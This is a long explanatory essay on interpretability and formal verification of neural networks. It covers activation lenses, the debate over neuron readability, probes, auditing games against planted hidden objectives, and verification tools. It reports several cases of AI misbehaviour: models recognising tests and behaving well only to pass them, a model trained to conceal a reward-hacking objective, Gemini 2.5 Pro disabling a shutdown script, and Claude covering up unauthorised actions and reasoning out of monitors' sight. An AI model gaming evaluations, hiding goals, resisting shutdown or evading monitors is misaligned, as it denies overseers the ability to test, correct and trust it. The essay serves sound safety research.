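Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt can give the wrong label. Suppose that strengthening a direction that represents "Texas" raises the score for "Texas" by 2 in each of ten prompts. It also raises the score for "Austin" by 6 in the one prompt that asks for a capital, but has no effect on "Austin" in the other nine. Using only that one prompt, the label would be "Austin". Averaged over all ten, "Texas" gains 2 and "Austin" gains 0.6, so the lens correctly labels the direction "Texas".

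When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The researchers found that only a few of these word-directions are strongly active at a time, and that most of the network's features lie outside them. When they suppressed this small part of the network's activity, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes certain information available to the whole brain, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

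In some evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had previously concealed. Testers can therefore check whether a model has recognised a test without writing so, and remove that recognition to see how the model behaves. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

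The researchers also predicted from their account that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say should change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, which suggests that the training worked through them rather than by making the model's character more ethical in general.

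A word's absence from the lens's readings is much weaker evidence than its presence. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

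### Are the neurons readable after all?

All these tools are based on the assumption that people can't make much sense of single neurons. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, disputed this in an essay that attracted a lot of attention. He had helped to create the assumption by co-writing the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and by starting a project at OpenAI in 2023 that could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

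In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says researchers misread the evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes an account of another neuron, which mostly responded to "pr" but also to apparently random strings of characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded those strings and found that they contained words with "pr".

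His main explanation for the remaining oddities is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with some now-standard improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judged 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap features because they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have overlapped them the most. Instead, the smallest versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars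 of all kinds, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a real difficulty for the superposition hypothesis, at least in image networks, although it rests largely on one person's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately and calls them poles. He gives preliminary estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

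The 1.7% and 90% figures do not show a rise in readability because, as thezvi points out, they are not like for like. They come from different models and different standards. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance would usually move the figure by no more than four percentage points. Whether another researcher would make the same judgements is a much bigger uncertainty.

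Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection, among others. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

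The objection matters because a broad enough label will fit almost anything. "Things to do with sea travel and old technology" would cover the texts that activate the *Titanic* neuron, but also many that don't. A label is useful if someone who has only the label can predict which new inputs will activate the neuron and how strongly.

Goodfire tested roughly this in the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model, given only a description, then judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated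 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is easier to reach than it sounds. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so for a neuron that responds to Colorado, even the vague description "an American state" would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The same paper also reports a stricter test, in which the researchers switched a neuron off, measured how much the model's predictions worsened, and then measured how much of the damage they could repair by putting in activations guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured most of what a typical neuron was contributing.

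Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions. One neuron they examined responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would pass nearly every test but be wrong when the neuron responded to tornadoes.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking what activates a neuron instead of what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, though the inputs otherwise have nothing in common. Judging neurons by what they do, Shone and Dunlap found that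 neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, so removing one neuron related to a fact may not remove the fact.

Nanda's other concern, according to Hindustan Times, is that even if people understand some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they have understood all of it. The newspaper's hypothetical example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Testing each neuron's description separately would not reveal this. Researchers could check that five waves accounted for nearly everything the modular addition network did, but no one has a comparable check for a large language model.

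Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, as with a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean. He also expects larger models to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, but larger models also have more neurons to keep track of. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of the activations they studied with only a 2.9% rise in loss. That left 320 neurons in each layer for each token, which form about 51,000 possible pairs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

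## Whether knowledge of the inside improves prediction

Goodfire's researchers checked their descriptions of neurons by predicting when each neuron would activate. A designer about to release a model wants to predict what the whole model will do, and can already learn a lot about that by running it and reading what it writes. Looking inside the model takes extra work, but is worthwhile if it helps predict behaviour on new inputs, or find a hidden tendency, better than methods that use only the outputs.

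Suppose a classifier that reads a model's activations can predict with 90% accuracy whether the model will refuse a request, and a person who reads only the requests is equally accurate. The activations may still improve prediction if the classifier and the person make different mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of requests and are both wrong on 1%. A developer who examined the disagreements would then find nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes.

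Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small success with a model that had answered a set of multiple-choice questions perfectly but got only 48.1% right when a suggestion of harm pushed it towards refusing. Suppressing a single feature connected with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The outputs had already shown that the model knew the answers. The experiment showed that one internal representation caused most of the mistakes, so the researchers could say what changing it would do. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), another group reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat both collections like remarks at a lab meeting.

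### Searching for a planted objective

Hidden tendencies are a harder test, because the people searching don't know what to measure. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game", in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted in it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting its quirks. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective.

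Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models favour 52 unusual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, writing numbers with needless decimal places and ending an answer with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer answers that showed 47 of these habits. The model also took up the other five, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the individual habits.

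At this point the model readily explained its behaviour. When a user asked about its habit of quoting odds, it replied that reward models had a bias towards them. In the last stage, Claude wrote questions meant to make the model confess, and the researchers trained the model to keep its secret. After that it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

The researchers also tried two less direct ways of questioning the model. In one, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in the other it continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. The training in concealment covered neither method. Marks's team had found that these methods revealed something about the reward model's biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. At 11.4%, an auditor who takes 20 samples has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one clue. But in the replication,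 both methods almost always failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They looked at the 20 features that were most active just before the model answered. One was active wherever the model showed one of the habits, such as adding a decimal point or telling the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the network connected the habits with what it had learned about reward models.

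This is an advantage over questioning, but Sheshadri and colleagues knew the objective before they looked. In the ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and also to machine learning. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have moved on to the next feature. The researchers ran no auditing game of their own and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

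*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more systematically. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates a model over several turns and then guesses its hidden behaviour. The researchers can change which tools the agent has. Some tools work only through the model's text, for instance by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. Others inspect or alter the model's activations. A third group uses a second model to write many varied inputs for the text-based techniques.

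The agent succeeded most often with this last group, so varied questioning worked better than looking inside. This is evidence against internal methods as AI agents now use them, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because an agent might see the right feature and not realise what it means, as a person might with a feature for chemistry. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training, and nobody knows which would be easier to find by questioning.

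### Readable features against plain probes

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared two ways of reading the inside of a model on a task with known answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect when a user was asking for something harmful. The simpler method was a linear probe. It takes the list of activations h at one point in the network and computes

score = w · h + b

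where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means that the request is probably harmful. The other method used the same formula, but replaced h with the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder and allowed only a few of the weights to be nonzero.

The researchers expected the probe that used a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests than the plain probe. A plain probe can use any pattern in thousands of activations, including patterns that separate the training examples only by chance. If the autoencoder's features were the concepts the model used, a probe with only a few of them should detect danger or violence without relying on chance patterns.

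They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some of the harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and its harmless requests with alarming text asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

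The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The plain probe reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single feature could separate even the training examples properly. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar requests. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

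They also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations to see whether the copy had lost any information. The score fell by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the larger drop, a probe that had misordered about one pair in 1,000 would misorder about one in 20. The information the autoencoder discarded therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, where a designer most needs a prediction.

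The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the rest so well. A plain probe trained on that data might have learned that anything with a question mark was safe. The plain probe's success was therefore partly due to the autoencoder, although Smith and colleagues think they could have found such flaws by other means.

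One task can't settle the value of a method, but several other groups had also reported poor results with sparse autoencoders, so the team gave research on them less priority. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how one of those groups, which had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, kept finding promising gains that vanished whenever it put more effort into the method it was comparing them with.

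The plain probe's better performance is evidence against the hope that knowledge people can read will predict better than knowledge they can't. The probe's weights are a list of thousands of numbers, which don't show how the model identifies a request as harmful. The result isn't evidence against internal methods in general, because the probe also reads the inside of the network. Smith and colleagues compared ways of reading activations with one another, so their result doesn't show how much either would add to a developer's careful reading of the request.

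### Removing a model's recognition of a test

Internal methods have the clearest advantage when a model's outputs are misleading. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its usual alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

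If a model recognises its tests, a clean result sets little or no limit on how often it might fail at other times, so the 0% was a poor guide to how this model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 8% is not a forecast for real use either. It might be too low because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition, or too high because altering activations can disturb a network in ways unrelated to tests. Alignment tests also put a model in tempting situations that ordinary users seldom create. A developer can conclude that the 0% was unreliable without knowing the right number.

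Nanda and Engels's team at DeepMind also investigated a case that needed no internal methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like a wish to survive. They predicted that a clearer instruction would stop the behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

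That explanation passed a predictive test and took much less work than a study of the model's activations would have. But it depended on the model's text describing its confusion openly, so the same approach would have been little use with Sheshadri's model, which had learned to give innocent explanations for its habits.

### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation of how a network works can fit its behaviour. For example, a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units. The first unit computes ReLU(a + b) and the second computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the first minus twice the second. One person examines the network and concludes that it checks whether exactly one input is on, while another concludes that it adds the inputs and checks whether the total is 1.

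| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output | Either but not both? | Total exactly 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |

Both explanations are right when the input is 0 or 1, but only the second is right when the input is 2.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks that had learned simple logical tasks and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several explanations met interpretability researchers' usual standards. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the network when the researchers intervened on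 its parts, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

Larger models seem to have a similar problem, although nobody can list every explanation of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that teams who mapped the features of the same model got different results. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether a language model contains a true set of concepts for an autoencoder to find.

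One reply, which Méloux and colleagues themselves mention, is to require an explanation to satisfy several criteria, since each additional one can rule out some of the candidates. Another is that a designer who wants predictions doesn't need a unique explanation. If two explanations agree about every input the system could receive, either will do for prediction. If they disagree about some input, the designer can find out which is wrong by running the network on it, as with the input of 2.

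This second reply works only if someone notices the disagreement. A researcher who has confirmed one explanation on a thousand inputs may not know that a rival exists, or where to look for an input that would distinguish the two. The explanation then has the same weakness as the straight line that fitted three points in the first section. The problem of untested inputs remains after looking inside, but it now applies to the explanation of the network instead of the network itself. This is often an improvement, because a short explanation is much easier to check for odd consequences than a billion weights.

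An older worry is that no short account exists. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a sufficiently complicated object may be its own simplest description. If that holds for a large network, any description shorter than the full list of weights must leave something out. Worden makes a similar argument about language models.

But a description can leave out nearly everything and still predict one thing well. DeepMind's team studied a model with 9 billion weights. Their plain probe, which consisted of a few thousand numbers, predicted with almost no mistakes which unfamiliar requests people would label as harmful. Nobody could reconstruct the model from the probe, or use it to find out whether the model flatters its users. If von Neumann's suggestion is true of networks, no short description can answer every question about one. Designers can still use short descriptions to answer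 particular questions that somebody has thought to ask.

### The laboratories change their aims

DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams both set out to understand networks completely, by breaking them into components people could interpret and working out how these fit together. They have since turned to narrower goals.

DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them mainly by how accurately they copied activations for a given number of active features. The copies got better, and a perfect copy would have been excellent news, but the researchers couldn't tell how much a small improvement mattered. They learned far more from trying to use the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as the one involving harmful requests.

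The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, picks a task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows the task to be a test of understanding, which can use any prediction that follows from the explanation and could turn out false. It also warns that a stand-in task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss a model that lied more carefully.

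Nanda has become much less hopeful. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He still supports the work because partial understanding has already proved useful.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had stressed how little its earlier work had achieved, while Lindsey puts more weight on how urgently people at Anthropic need the results. One reason for the urgency is that reading a model's text may stop being enough to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems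 without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read activations directly.

The other main reason is that people need to explain things models have done. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey points out that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation prompted it. The written record may not show this, particularly if the model was concealing something.

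Monitoring shows what a model is doing now and investigation explains what it has already done, so neither is quite prediction. Either can still prevent harm, if a monitor raises an alarm before the model acts or if an investigation finds a cause that developers can remove from the next model. Lindsey's team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour, which is much closer to the designer's original problem. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

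### The case for still trying to understand everything

The main argument for complete understanding is that every narrower method requires researchers to choose what to look for. A probe for harmful requests detects only harmful requests, and removing a model's recognition of tests helps only a tester who suspects that the model has recognised one. If researchers could account for everything a network does, they would also find tendencies that nobody had thought to look for, such as emergent misalignment, which experts failed to predict.

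Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that success in interpretability might let developers weaken the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, know why it had done something strange, and monitor it in use with something close to a perfect brain scan. The essay doesn't claim that this is near, and it quotes a warning from Chris Olah, a founder of the field, that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

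Even a nearly complete account of a model's neurons might not be enough to reliably predict the behaviour they produce together. Suppose researchers have correctly described 95% of the neurons, and some behaviour depends on 50 of them acting together. If the mistakes fall at random, the chance that all 50 descriptions are right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of predicting the behaviour correctly could be higher, because many neurons contribute little and a slightly wrong description may do no harm.

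Some critics think the pragmatic approach will prevent the field from ever getting that far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that internal methods require the extra work of examining the network's internals but are judged against methods that don't. The research that survives is whatever did well on the chosen measure, which may not be the research that taught anyone how the network works. The post also criticises tools that translate activations into words, because their output may describe thoughts the network never had.

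DeepMind's team partly answers the criticism, since it accepts a successful prediction as evidence of understanding even if the prediction has no obvious use. The criticism still has some force, because later models may stop writing out their reasoning. While models write out most of it, reading it takes little effort and is hard to improve on. A researcher who drops every method of studying a model's internals that works less well today may have nothing ready if that changes.

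In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have said in advance how they would be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world before he had worked it out. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The post concedes that the first view might be right and that some researchers should act on it, but objects that too many already do, because they find such work the most attractive. It recommends that people following their curiosity check after a couple of weeks whether they have found anything that works on a real task.

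The strongest recent evidence for the ambitious programme is Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. Several people at OpenAI called it one of the great moments in the subject's history, but thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers themselves, including Leo Gao, thought it was merely fine. Hindustan Times says it is too early to know whether the approach will work on the millions of neurons in the most advanced models. Anthropic published its new priorities seven weeks after Cammarata's essay.

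## Proving properties of a trained network

A mathematical proof about a network can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody would have thought of. A test covers only the inputs someone tried, and an explanation of the network can be wrong about inputs nobody checked. Computer scientists call this use of proof formal verification, and they have long applied it to programs that people wrote. They have had less success with neural networks, partly because the networks are large and partly because many of the properties people care about are hard to state mathematically.

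### What no general procedure can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a file. Take a program P that deletes nothing, and add an instruction at the end to delete a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program finishes, but Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can do that.

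Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Programmers can still prove things about how particular programs behave, and some designs for self-improving machines require such a proof before each change.

The theorem does not apply to a network with fixed weights and a bounded set of inputs, because one pass through it always finishes after a known number of steps. A computer also stores each input with a limited number of digits, so one could in principle test every combination of inputs. But five inputs of 32 bits each have 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48, which is too many to test.

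There is a better method for networks built from ReLU units. Each unit is either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once someone fixes which units are on, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so a computer can quickly work out whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the property. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which could be up to 2^300, or about 10^90, for a network with 300 units.

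Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such networks is NP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but a method that always found violations quickly could also solve many other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, such as finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions like "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". If true is 1 and false is 0, let s = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃). Then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these results is the number of conditions that hold. The network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the designer can exclude values that are neither true nor false. Deciding whether the network can reach the full total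 then means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 verification tools. The contest included 100 networks that encoded random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved them all.

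An agent can save notes, run programs it has written and act on the results, so the agent and its tools together form a general-purpose computer. If an agent runs program P and sends an email when P finishes, predicting whether it will ever send the email requires deciding whether P finishes. With unlimited memory, the agent is therefore subject to Rice's theorem. Real memory is finite, but as with Turing's Manchester computer, it has far too many states for this to help. A developer could limit the number of steps, but a proof would still have to cover anything the tools might return.

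### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and a designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest values of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

That is correct but doesn't settle the question. For y to be 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and no more than 0.5 in the second. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on the same x.

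Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x. Above 0.5, both units are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The function is linear on each half, so its extremes are easy to find. The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, which proves the property.

Splitting 20 units this way can produce about a million cases, so verification tools first try to get better bounds without splitting. Linear bound propagation uses straight lines as bounds, where interval arithmetic uses fixed numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never above the line 0.5x and never below the line x − 0.5. Subtracting each line from x shows that y is at least 0.5x, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The resulting bounds, 0 and 0.5, match the true range of y.

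The choice of lines affects how tight the bounds are. A flat line at 0 also lies on or below ReLU(x − 0.5), but with it the upper limit on y would be x, which can be as high as 1. The best tools adjust the lines step by step to tighten the bounds, much as training adjusts weights.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose to prove the property, the tool picks a unit that could be on or off and splits the problem into two cases, each with tighter bounds. It drops any case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. This method, called branch and bound, continues until the tool has proved every case, found an input that breaks the property or run out of time.

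Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, limited the number of cases in a different way. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that Reluplex delays splitting into cases, leaving units undecided for as long as it can. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

### From aircraft to language models

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and gives a score to each of five possible advisories. One of the ten properties is, roughly, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

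Checking one property of one network originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, completed them all. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The table shows its results on some of the other networks.

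| What the network does | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises objects (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognises objects (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

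Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The VGG16 problems each concern small changes to one photograph, and some allow only one pixel to vary. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights than VGG16, but their arithmetic is more complicated. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so fixing which units are on doesn't make the calculation linear. These transformers had only two or three layers, and the researchers who proposed the problems had simplified the transformers to make verification easier.

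Llama 3.3 70B, the language model in which researchers planted a hidden objective, has about 500 times as many weights as VGG16. Users can also type anything into it, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof about small changes to one prompt would cover almost none of them.

Designers can make a network easier to verify by training it with verification in mind, though this usually makes it less accurate. The competition included classifiers of small colour photographs trained this way. One was right on 83.5% of the test photographs, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay right on 66.0% of the test photographs if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, was right on only 57.2% and provably stayed right under such changes on 35.5%.

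The verification tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN in the main track and 94 wrong or unsupported ones from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample.

A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. These results may be correct, but the researchers who chose the problems had left out most of those with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof might well go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other networks.

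Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round their results. If an output is very close to the allowed limit, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs.

### Deciding what to prove

All these properties are conditions on numbers. A common one is that a small change to a picture must not change its label, but a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies this. The designer must also require the label to be correct, which is possible because people have already labelled the test photographs.

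Nobody can write "causes no harm" as a condition on a language model's outputs, because the condition would have to specify which text is acceptable. "Take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one medicine and could be fatal for another. Whether it harms anyone also depends on the reader, who is not part of the network. A designer could train a second network to score text for harm, then try to prove that the first never produces text with a high score. But the proof would cover only the score, and the second network's training also leaves some of its behaviour unspecified.

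One of the sentence classifiers in the competition has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers used a language model to represent each sentence as 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. They generated many rewordings of each question and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all their representations. The property to prove is that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in each box.

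Even when a tool proves this, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. The 662 counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

ACAS Xu is easier because engineers know what each input and output means. But proving that a network gives the right advisory doesn't guarantee that two aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on the sensors, the pilots and how the aircraft move.

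### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Ordinary verification tools work without knowledge of the method a network has learned. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), tried to use that knowledge to shorten proofs about small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the network on all of them would prove how often it is right, but this takes a lot of computation. If a researcher knows that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can instead build the proof by measuring how much more attention the larger number gets in each of 4,096 pairs, and checking separately that the copying works.

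Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding makes proofs shorter. Researchers can also use proofs to grade rival explanations of a network, rather than relying on which sounds more convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. If a network is right 99% of the time but a proof based on an explanation guarantees only 40%, the explanation probably leaves out something important.

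The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Suppose the explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which pushes the score for the right answer up or down by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof will fail.

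The networks in this study had one attention layer and no layers of ordinary neurons, and the proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about them. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

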